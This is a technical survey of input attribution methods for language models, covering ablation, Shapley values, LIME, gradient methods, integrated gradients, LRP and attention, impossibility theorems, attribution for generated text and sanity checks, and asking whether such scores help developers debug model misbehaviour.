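# Do input attribution scores help developers fix language model misbehaviour?

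## What input attribution scores are and what helping a developer would mean

Input attribution methods explain one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much it influenced that output. They are also called feature attribution or input salience methods. For a language model, the parts are usually words, pieces of words or whole passages of the prompt, and software tends to show the numbers as coloured highlights over the text. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) observe in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that debugging seems to be the motive behind many of the methods. When a model has produced a wrong or biased answer, the developer consults the highlights to see which words caused it. The scores help if developers who consult them find, explain and fix more faults than developers who do not. This is a separate question from whether the formulas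 behind the scores are sound, and researchers have studied the formulas far more often than the developers.

### The number that a method explains

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers. The model then normalises the last layer's activity at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, a step that *DePass* (2025) writes out in full. The result is one number for every token in the vocabulary, its logit. The softmax function turns logits $\ell$ into probabilities,

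$$P(v)=\frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}},$$

and the system picks a next token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A long answer is therefore a long series of separate predictions.

An attribution method explains a single number $f(x)$, which somebody has to choose. For a single token, it can be the logit or the log-probability. For a whole answer $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a prompt $x$, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the sum of the token log-probabilities, $\sum_t \log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. Contrastive attribution uses the difference between the model's output score for the token it produced and its output score for a named alternative. These choices can highlight different words in the same prompt. For example, the words that made a refusal begin with "Sorry" may not be the ones that shaped the rest of it.

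Given the target, a method returns one score $\phi_i$ for each of the $d$ parts of the input. Many methods also need a baseline input $b$, an "empty" version of the prompt made of zeros, mask tokens or neutral words, with which they compare the real one. Some methods then satisfy completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=f(x)-f(b).$$

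In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) give an example of what a developer sees when using Captum, Meta's open-source library of attribution methods. Their prompt introduced Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and left the model to list his interests. The answer they scored was golf, hiking and cooking. The city scored +1.08 for golf. The name "Dave" scored +0.47 for golf and −0.45 for cooking, which they read as a possible sign of bias.

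Two related techniques are also called "attribution" but have different purposes. Training-data attribution tries to find the training examples that pushed a model towards an output. Source citations link a chatbot's claims to documents that are supposed to support them, but a document can support a claim without having caused the model to make it.

### Scores from changing the input

The most direct method is ablation: remove or mask one part, run the model again and record the change.

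$$\phi_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without part $i$. Ablation takes one forward pass (one run of the model) per part. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this prohibitive for modern networks. Scoring every token of a 100,000-token prompt takes 100,000 extra runs, though scoring whole paragraphs takes fewer.

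When an attribution method removes part of the input, it has to put something in its place. Tokenisers can split "spending" into two pieces, and masking one piece leaves a string that no person would write. Miglani and colleagues point out that changing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" produces a city that does not exist, and the model's reaction to it may have little to do with the real city's influence. They advise swapping the whole name for another city.

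Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, deal with parts that act together. Start from the baseline input and add the real parts one at a time in some order, noting how much the output moves when part $i$ enters. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[f(x_{S_\pi\cup\{i\}})-f(x_{S_\pi})\right],$$

where $\pi$ runs over the $d!$ orders, $S_\pi$ holds the parts that entered before $i$, and $x_S$ is the input with only the parts in $S$ present. The scores satisfy completeness. An exact calculation has to run the model on all $2^d$ subsets, over a million for twenty parts, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about there. Tools sample orders at random instead.

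LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) masks many random subsets of the input and records the output for each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which parts were present, giving more weight to masked copies that are closer to the original. The fitted coefficients are the scores. For short texts, Bastings and colleagues tried between 100 and 3,000 masked copies per example. A variant, KernelSHAP, chooses the weights so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) compared methods but ran KernelSHAP only on an image model, because it required too much computation on the larger language models.

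All of these methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work through a hosted service that reports probabilities. If the service returns only text, the developer has to estimate the probabilities by sampling many answers.

### Scores from inside the network

Gradient methods need the weights. A token is a discrete symbol with no derivative, so they differentiate with respect to its embedding, the vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ that stands for it inside the network. The gradient norm

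$$\phi_i=\lVert\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i}f(x)\rVert_2$$

measures how sharply the output would respond to a tiny change in that vector. It is never negative, so it cannot separate words that favour the output from words that oppose it. Gradient times input,

$$\phi_i=\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i}f(x)\cdot\mathbf{x}_i,$$

has a sign. It treats the network as if it were linear around the input, the first-order Taylor expansion that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives as the basis of gradient-based attribution.

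Both go wrong where the network has flattened out. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, yet the slope at 1 is only 0.034, and gradient times input reports a nearly irrelevant feature. Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\phi_i=(\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{b}_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i}f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

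In the same example it recovers the full 0.993. It satisfies completeness for any baseline, but the choice of baseline affects how it divides the total among the parts.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. In a linear layer each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

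$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{\sum_k x_kw_{kj}+\varepsilon}\,R_j,$$

with a small $\varepsilon$ to prevent division by zero. The total stays the same, or nearly so, from layer to layer. In a purely linear network the result equals ablation, at a fraction of the price. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, also multiply activations together and apply softmax inside their layers, and those operations need extra rules. AttnLRP is one such set of rules, though You and colleagues prove that its scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

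Attention weights are the candidate that needs the least extra computation, because the model already computes them. They determine how much each position draws on each other position within a layer. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices $A$ of successive layers, $\tilde A^{(l)}=A^{(l)}\tilde A^{(l-1)}$, to trace the flow back to the input. The product leaves out most of the computation, including the content that attention moves between positions and the feed-forward layers. It is also not specific to an output. Achtibat and colleagues raise this second objection, which is serious for debugging because a developer who asks why the model wrote one word and not another gets the same map for both.

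| Method | Needs the model's internals? | Rough cost for $d$ parts |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | No | $d$ extra forward passes |
| Shapley values | No | $2^d$ forward passes exactly; about $d$ per sampled order |
| LIME | No | Hundreds to thousands of forward passes |
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | Yes | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Typically 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
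| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Yes | About one forward and one backward pass |
| Attention weights | Yes | One forward pass |

### Two cue words

Suppose a moderation model outputs 1 (flag) if a message contains "kill" or "shoot", and 0 otherwise. It flags a film crew member's message, "kill the lights before we shoot". Let $f(1,1)$ be the output with both words present, $f(1,0)$ with only "kill", $f(0,1)$ with only "shoot", and $f(0,0)$ with neither. Then $f(1,1)=f(1,0)=f(0,1)=1$ and $f(0,0)=0$.

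Under ablation, removing "kill" gives a score of $f(1,1)-f(0,1)=1-1=0$, and removing "shoot" also gives 0. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the words can be added. If "kill" is added first, the output rises from 0 to 1, so "kill" scores 1 and "shoot" scores 0. If "shoot" is added first, the scores are reversed. Each word's Shapley value is therefore 0.5.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the same situation with a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero, so the gradient norm and gradient times input score both cues 0, as ablation does. Integrated gradients gives each cue 0.5 because the path from an empty baseline includes the sloping part. LIME gives each cue a score between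 0 and 0.5, depending on how strongly the fit favours copies close to the original.

A developer who sees two zeros would conclude that neither word matters and look elsewhere, perhaps in the system prompt or the rest of the sentence, even though these two words are responsible. A developer who sees 0.5 and 0.5 would correctly identify both words but would probably infer, wrongly, that deleting "kill" would halve the output and might bring it below the threshold for flagging. Deleting it would leave the output at 1. If the developer then retrains the model on harmless uses of "kill" alone, the film crew's message still gets flagged.

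A different model might flag a message only when both words are present. Sarpong and Commey work through this case as $f=x_1x_2$.

| Scores for "kill", "shoot" | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values, empty baseline | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

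All the scores here are calculated correctly, but the Shapley values are identical for two models that call for different edits. Deleting one word clears the message in the right-hand column but does nothing in the left-hand one. Ablation scores do differ between the two models, but in the left-hand column they are zero for both the cue words and "the", whereas Shapley values are 0.5 for each cue word and zero for "the". Scores can also depend on the baseline, which is the input used for comparison. If the baseline already contains "kill", integrated gradients on the right-hand model assigns 0 to "kill" and 1 to "shoot".

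Deleting both words at once reveals their effect, since the output falls from 1 to 0. Captum lets users group parts of a prompt and ablate them together, but someone has to guess the group first, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 499,500 pairs. A person who reads the film crew's message would probably try the right pair within a minute, without any scores.

### Faithful scores and plausible scores

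Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the model used, and plausibility is how reasonable they look to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the two should be kept separate, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

A method that reliably agrees with human expectations is of little use for debugging, because the developer needs to know where the model departs from them. Bastings and colleagues recount earlier findings about movie reviews and BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often retrain as a text classifier. BERT learned to judge reviews by phrases such as "3 out of 10" and to ignore most of the remaining text. Such a phrase is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but should not decide it. Highlights on "3 out of 10" would be correct but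 look odd, while highlights on "dull" and "tedious" would look sensible but hide the fault.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe what a network "used", so researchers rely on proxies. A common one replaces the highest-scoring tokens first and checks whether the model's confidence drops quickly. Achtibat and colleagues did this with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. To measure plausibility, they checked whether the scores fell on the annotated answer in a question-answering dataset, though they acknowledged that a model may rely on other text too. Different proxies can rank attribution methods differently, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

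Different attribution methods can give a developer conflicting scores for the same input. Bastings and colleagues ran four methods on one sentence with a BERT sentiment classifier. The gradient norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected the classifier of reacting to actors' names could have found evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

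### What would count as help

Debugging involves at least four steps, and a tool may serve one of them and be useless for the rest.

The developer first has to notice a fault. Often the wrong answer is enough to reveal it, and attribution scores don't help with this step. Scores could help when the model gives the right answer for a bad reason, as with the review classifier, which does well on ordinary test data. But someone would have to inspect the highlighted words even though the outputs look fine.

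Scores seem best suited to the next step, locating the cause, but they can only point to places in the input. If the cause is in the training data, the highlighted words are at most a clue. The model may also rely on a shortcut that no single word carries, such as a grammatical pattern, and Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person would spot one from a dozen highlights. Even when scores clearly locate a problem in the input, its cause can remain unclear. Miglani and colleagues used Shapley values on a prompt with four worked examples of review classification, followed by a favourable review. All four examples lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer, "Positive", and the one that lowered it most was itself a glowing review labelled "Positive". A developer can learn from this which example to suspect, but not why it does harm.

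To fix the problem, the developer can reword the prompt, change the training data, retrain the model or add a filter, and attribution scores don't specify which to choose. Finally, the developer has to check the fix on new inputs. Scores might show that a retrained model still relies on the old shortcut. But if the attribution method has poor faithfulness, the scores might shift to more sensible words even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

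Scores help if developers who see them do better at one of these steps than developers who do the same task without them, the no-explanation control. Better can mean finding more faults, diagnosing them more accurately, making repairs that hold up on fresh inputs, or getting the same results in less time. User satisfaction doesn't show that scores help, because people can like a plausible highlight that misleads them. Sarpong and Commey adopt an established division of evaluations into those that involve no people, those that give ordinary users simplified tasks, and those that have experts do the real task. Most attribution studies involve no people, so a good result in one suggests that scores could help developers but doesn't measure whether they do.

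The control group also needs to be able to edit the prompt and run the model again, since anyone who can run a language model can do this. Each attempt takes one run, requires no access to the weights or special software, and shows the new output instead of an estimate of influence. This is ablation by hand, in which a person chooses what to change and can delete two words together, rephrase a sentence or test a hunch about tone. If the control group can't do this, the study will overstate how much the scores help.

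Attribution scores should have an advantage over a developer's hunches when a prompt contains many thousands of tokens, including retrieved documents and tool outputs, and any line might have caused the misbehaviour. An experiment on twenty-word movie reviews could miss that advantage entirely.

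## What mathematics says a score can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that, for a large class of methods, a high score on part of the input does not guarantee that changing that part will move the output in the direction of the score's sign. Developers usually read a high score as predicting exactly this. The proof is in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. The main theorem covers integrated gradients and the Shapley-value tools known as SHAP, two of the most widely used methods.

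### One feature, two functions

Suppose a model has a single numerical feature, with a baseline input of 0 and a real input of 1. Compare two such models:

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=4x-3x^2.$$

Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input. Integrated gradients gives them the same score:

$$\int_0^1 1\,d\alpha=1\quad\text{for } f,\qquad \int_0^1(4-6\alpha)\,d\alpha=4-3=1\quad\text{for } g.$$

When $x$ rises from 1 to 1.1, the output of $f$ rises to 1.1, while the output of $g$ falls to 0.77. A user who took the score of 1 to mean that increasing the feature increases the output would be right about $f$ but wrong about $g$, which peaks at $x=2/3$ and then falls. A score of 0 can also mislead. The function $h(x)=x^2-x$ gets a score of 0 because it equals 0 at both $x=0$ and $x=1$, but at $x=1$ it is rising as steeply as $f$.

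Each of these scores correctly gives the effect of moving $x$ from 1 back to 0, but it doesn't determine the effect of a small step from 1. Switching to another complete method wouldn't help, because with one feature, completeness forces the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues set the problem up as a statistical test. A user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within a small interval around its present value and the other features stay put. There are two candidate answers, for example "it rises" and "it falls". The user sees only the scores and has to choose. Call the user's worst-case success rate on rising models the specificity, and the worst-case success rate on falling models the sensitivity. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on each. Someone who always answers "falls"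 gets 0 and 1. Either way the two rates add up to 1, and the theorem is that no rule for reading the scores can beat this:

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

The theorem assumes that the method satisfies completeness and is linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$, then feature $j$ gets the score that the method would give it for $f_j$ alone. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the interval that the user cares about, and that the class of possible models includes functions that follow the candidate curve inside the interval and straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet this last condition.

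The proof builds a counterexample, which is simple with one feature. The baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the interval around the input runs from 0.9 to 1.1. Inside the interval, the model follows the falling line $3-2x$, which equals 1 at $x=1$. From the left edge of the interval, a straight line runs back to the baseline, where the model can take any value. If that value is 0, completeness makes the score $1-0=1$. If it is 6, the score is $-5$. Any behaviour near the input can therefore go with any score. A model that falls near the input and one that rises there can both score 1, so a rule that uses only the score must treat them alike. With more features, the construction adds the others in as constants, and linearity reduces the problem to this case.

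The theorem is about what a user can't infer from the scores of methods that meet completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and, on suitably smooth models, integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

### How far the result carries

The success rates in the theorem are worst cases over every model in the class, and training doesn't select for the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues addressed this objection in two ways. First, they proved that for the simple family $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the true slope at least a quarter of the time for a range of baselines. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested how well scores predicted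 whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was near chance on the images.

None of these were language models, and the features in the image tests were single pixels, which matter far less individually than words do. The question is also somewhat different for text, because a developer deletes or replaces a word rather than slightly changing its embedding. If a word can only be present or absent, there is no interval and the theorem doesn't apply as stated. But a word has thousands of possible replacements, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values. So a score for "Palm Coast" computed against mask tokens probably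 doesn't guarantee anything about how the model would behave with "Miami" in its place.

Some routes stay open. For small enough changes the gradient is reliable, and in the example above the slopes at $x=1$ are 1 for $f$ and $-2$ for $g$, which separates them at once. For larger changes, the user can make the change and look. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of input, and the user wants to know whether any change of up to $\delta$ in one feature moves the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that trying $n$ random values never raises a false alarm and catches a real effect with probability of at least

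$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L=1$, a 5% change in the input and a 1% change in the output, five runs are enough for 92%. The number of runs rises sharply when features can act together: the estimate for ten features at the same settings is roughly 20,000. Nobody knows a useful value of $L$ for a large language model, so the formula can indicate how the number of runs grows but can't be used to calculate how many a particular model needs.

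For debugging, this favours editing the prompt and running it again, using scores to suggest which edits to try first. Scores may well be useful for that on real models, but completeness and linearity give no reason to expect it. Developers could also score groups of features instead of single ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a separate impossibility result for ordinary scores, on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for scores on groups.

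### Generated text raises more than one question

Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the user has already decided what question to ask. This is easy with a classifier, which has one input and one output. It is harder with a language model, because the tokens it generates become part of its input. The first half of an answer is therefore both something to explain and a possible explanation of the second half.

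Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that scores for generated text have no definite meaning until someone specifies five things, together called the "contract". In Nguyen's running example, a prompt asks for a French translation of "The dog is black", and the model answers "Le chien est noir". The table specifies the five things for a developer who wants to know which word of the prompt accounts for "noir".

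| Element | What it settles | For "noir" |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Which number the method explains | The log-probability of "noir" |
| Conditioning | What stays fixed | "Le chien est" stays in the input but can't receive a score |
| Output | Which part of the answer is in question | The token "noir" |
| Process | How the model generates | Left to right, one token at a time |
| Eligible features | What can receive a score | The words of the prompt |

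Under this contract, the highest score falls on "black". If the generated words can also receive scores, most of the score moves to "Le chien est", because those words strongly predict what kind of word comes next. Both maps can be right, but it is a mistake to conclude from the second map that the prompt hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

The fallacy has practical consequences when a model summarises a document and inserts a fact that isn't there. Suppose a developer runs an attribution method on the invented word and finds most of the score on the summary's own preceding words and little on the source. These scores only show which tokens helped to predict the next one, so the developer could be wrong to conclude that the preceding words caused the error and to change how the model generates text, for instance its decoding settings. To find out whether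 something in the source prompted the invention, the developer has to hold the partial summary fixed and score only the document. That might point to a confusing passage, which the developer could then edit or remove.

Nguyen works at Guide Labs, a company that develops language models with built-in explanations, so Nguyen has an interest in showing that scores for ordinary models are hard to trust. The paper states that the views are Nguyen's own. The translation example does not depend on trusting Nguyen, and the model and questions in the main experiment are public.

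### Measurements on a mixture-of-experts model

That experiment used OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. Nguyen had it answer 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens each and ran integrated gradients on every generated token. On average, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total score (ignoring signs), the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to the chat template, the formatting tokens that mark whose turn it is, and much of that went to a start-of-text token with no content.

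When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.63, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed in the top five. Rankings that explained a token's logit correlated at only 0.57 with rankings that explained its log-probability. A developer who checks the five highest-scoring tokens would therefore often check different ones depending on a software default. These results come from one small model's short answers to short questions, and the figures will differ elsewhere. In a long answer, the model's own tokens make up more of the input, so I expect the problem to grow.

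OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, also shows a weakness in completeness. In such models, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The router switches experts along the path that integrated gradients follows, and the output jumps at each switch. Gradients don't capture these jumps, so the scores omit part of the change in output. On 60 of the questions, the median discrepancy between the sum of the scores and the true change in output was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding steps did not reliably reduce it. When Nguyen fixed the routing to match that of the real input, the discrepancy fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models, Mixtral and an early Qwen model, showed the same broad pattern.

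The incomplete scores were still informative. Deleting tokens in order of their scores damaged the prediction faster than deleting them in random order for 91% of the generated tokens. In the reverse test, which restores tokens, score order beat random order for 78%. Beating a random order is a weak test, but the size of the discrepancy was only weakly related to how well the ranking did. Completeness therefore seems a poor guide to usefulness, since complete scores can mislead and incomplete ones can rank tokens sensibly. Nguyen also correctly points out that integrated gradients falls outside the impossibility theorem because it is incomplete on this model, but that does not guarantee that the method works.

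### Tracing influence through the answer

Holding the generated text fixed has a cost of its own. If a misleading line in the source led to an early sentence of the summary, and that sentence led to the invented fact, the scores will miss the whole indirect route. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE to recover it. They run any ordinary attribution method on each generated sentence, with all earlier text eligible, set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. The result is a table $A$ of direct influences. Total influence adds up every route through the text:

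$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

Say a prompt has two sentences. Sentence one accounts for 0.8 of the influence on the model's first reasoning step, and sentence two for 0.2. The reasoning step then accounts for 0.9 of the influence on the final answer, and sentence two for 0.1. If we count only direct influence, sentence one scores 0 for the answer. CAGE also counts influence that passes through the reasoning step, so sentence one scores $0.9\times0.8=0.72$ and sentence two scores $0.1+0.9\times0.2=0.28$. Walker and Ewetz call their table of influences an attribution graph, a name other researchers use for maps of influence through a model's layers.

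CAGE was tested on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test used arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences and measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences that received roughly an equal share of the score. CAGE beat direct scoring in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. It also did better in every reported deletion test. But coverage stayed modest. With sentence-by-sentence ablation on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it rose from 0.26 to 0.44, and no combination exceeded 0.64. Coverage is also closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness, because it assumes that the model used each relevant sentence about equally.

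Walker and Ewetz make simplifications that matter for debugging. They assume that influence multiplies along a chain, which need not hold in a transformer. They also drop negative influence because it makes the sums unstable, though they acknowledge that it can carry valuable information. As a result, the scores would not show the influence of a safety instruction that made a harmful answer less likely but failed to prevent it.

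Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, address a different weakness. Their method explains one next token at a time and doesn't pass influence back through earlier ones. It targets the flat regions where gradient scores fail. For each input token $i$ it computes

$$\phi_i=M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i),$$

where $M_i$ estimates how much information attention carries from token $i$ to the prediction, $S_i$ measures curvature (how fast the gradient itself changes), $I_i$ is the shift in the predicted distribution when the token is masked, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights.

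Curvature helps where the output is levelling off but not where it is completely flat. In the moderation model where either "kill" or "shoot" is enough, HETA would score both words 0, as ablation does. HETA's scores are also never negative, so they can't show which words opposed the output.

Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA beat nine other methods by large margins on four models, the largest of which was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In one faithfulness test on the older GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 and the runner-up 2.05. In another test, they joined a passage of fiction to a passage of science, asked a question about the science, and subtracted the share of the score on the fiction from the share on the relevant science words. This difference can't exceed 1 for HETA, but the reported values go up to 5.10, which makes the result harder to interpret. Two OpenAI models, not people,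 marked the relevant words. HETA also needs more time and memory than simpler methods, and for the 70-billion-parameter model the researchers computed curvature in only the last six layers.

### Models trained to handle missing words

Guide Labs' own answer is to change the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), which Nguyen co-wrote, defines a token's score by ablation, replacing the token with a symbol that means "nothing here". It sets two requirements for trusting the score. Agreement requires that scores predict the effect of the replacement to within a stated tolerance. Validity requires that the model's training included such replacements. Ordinary language models fail on validity because they never learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information.

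Their model, Steerling-8B, meets the second requirement by design. It is a diffusion language model. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask symbol, and the model learns to fill them in, so a prompt with a masked word resembles the inputs it was trained on.

It is less certain that the token scores agree with the effect of masking. Madsen and colleagues define the scores by replacement but compute them using integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline. The two methods can give different results, as they do for the moderation model. Integrated gradients also evaluates the model on blends of mask and word that it was never trained on. Their four interpretability metrics test a separate part of the design, which routes predictions through human-readable concepts, and none compares token scores with the effect of masking. A developer using Steerling could avoid the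 issue by masking the word and running the model again, and would have more reason to trust the result than with an ordinary model.

Steerling is also weaker than comparable open models. It averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, against 60.0% for Llama 3 8B, and after instruction tuning it scored 33.6% against 55.4% on a set of six. Madsen and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the comparison models using 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, and their smaller experiments suggest that the performance lost to the design doesn't grow with scale. But a developer whose product already runs on another model would have to replace that model to use this approach for debugging.

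## Tests of whether scores depend on the model

Attribution scores can help with debugging only if they depend on the model. If the highlights are the same for a faulty model and a repaired one, developers can't use them to find the fault or confirm the repair. Dependence on the model is a much weaker requirement than predicting the effect of an edit, which is the subject of the impossibility theorems, and researchers can test it directly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested it for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and some popular methods failed.

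### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages. Adebayo and colleagues scored every pixel of an image, randomised the layer nearest the output, and scored the same image again. They then randomised the next layer down, and continued until no learned weights remained. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs. At each stage they compared the new scores with the originals, using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity. In a variant of the test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

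In the second test, the researchers randomly permuted the training labels, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces the same scores for it as for a network trained on the correct labels, those scores can't reflect the relationship between images and labels that the properly trained network learned.

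Plain gradients changed under both tests, as did GradCAM, a coarse heat map computed from a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network, hardly changed when the weights were scrambled. The same was true of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and GradCAM maps together. Both guided methods produced maps that looked like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model.

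With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible through several stages of scrambling, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost at once. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 1, and a scrambled network has gradients of −1.2, 0.4, 0.8 and −0.5 at those pixels. The products are 0, 0, 0.72 and −0.5. The dark pixels score zero whatever the weights are, so a viewer who ignores the signs still sees the shape of the object.

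Methods that remove parts of the input did better. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that they reliably passed the weight test on one network for tables and three for images. But the way the input is divided into parts can still affect the scores, whatever the model has learned. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the outlines in LIME and KernelSHAP maps kept a similarity of about 0.86 to the originals after the model's weights were completely scrambled, although the ranking of the pixels changed. Before running the model, the tools had cut the image into patches whose boundaries followed shapes in the image.

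### Why a pass is not enough

A method can pass both tests and still be useless. For example, a method could use the model's weights to seed a random number generator and return the random numbers as scores. It would pass both tests because changing any weight would change every score. Passing shows that the scores depend on the model in some way, but a developer needs them to depend on what the model did with the particular input.

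Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved a version of this for one of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. For matching patches of two maps $A$ and $B$, the structural similarity index multiplies a comparison of the average scores by a second factor,

$$\frac{c+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{c+\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)},$$

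where $c$ is a small constant and the covariance measures how far the scores in the two maps rise and fall together. Pure noise has zero covariance with everything, which makes the second factor tiny. A noisy method therefore looks admirably sensitive to the model. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, and this may be part of the reason they did so well.

Their other objection is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the model in place. If the lower layers filter out a patch of grass, no upper layer can respond to it, and a faithful method should score the grass near zero before and after scrambling. Strong signals also tend to persist, since their theorem shows that if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another with the same number of activations, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomly weighted unit. Many networks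 also have skip connections, which carry activity around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections, its outputs stayed clearly correlated with the originals. Transformers have skip connections around every attention and feed-forward block, so the same caution applies to language models.

These two effects help to explain why guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly when the weights change, yet clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the drop in the network's confidence. Five of the six researchers, including Binder, had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in defending it. But Zimmermann and Loho, who were promoting methods of their own in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), also found guided backpropagation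 ahead of integrated gradients on all six measures they reported for the image network VGG16. They had first picked favourable layers for guided backpropagation, which makes it look better in the comparison.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, trace the earlier failures to the choice of task. An image of a digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and the correct maps for the two would look alike. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks without this problem. In one, each input was a pair of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the image from one group of categories (here, the espresso). Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed on this task because it highlighted both pictures for an untrained network but only the espresso for a trained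 one.

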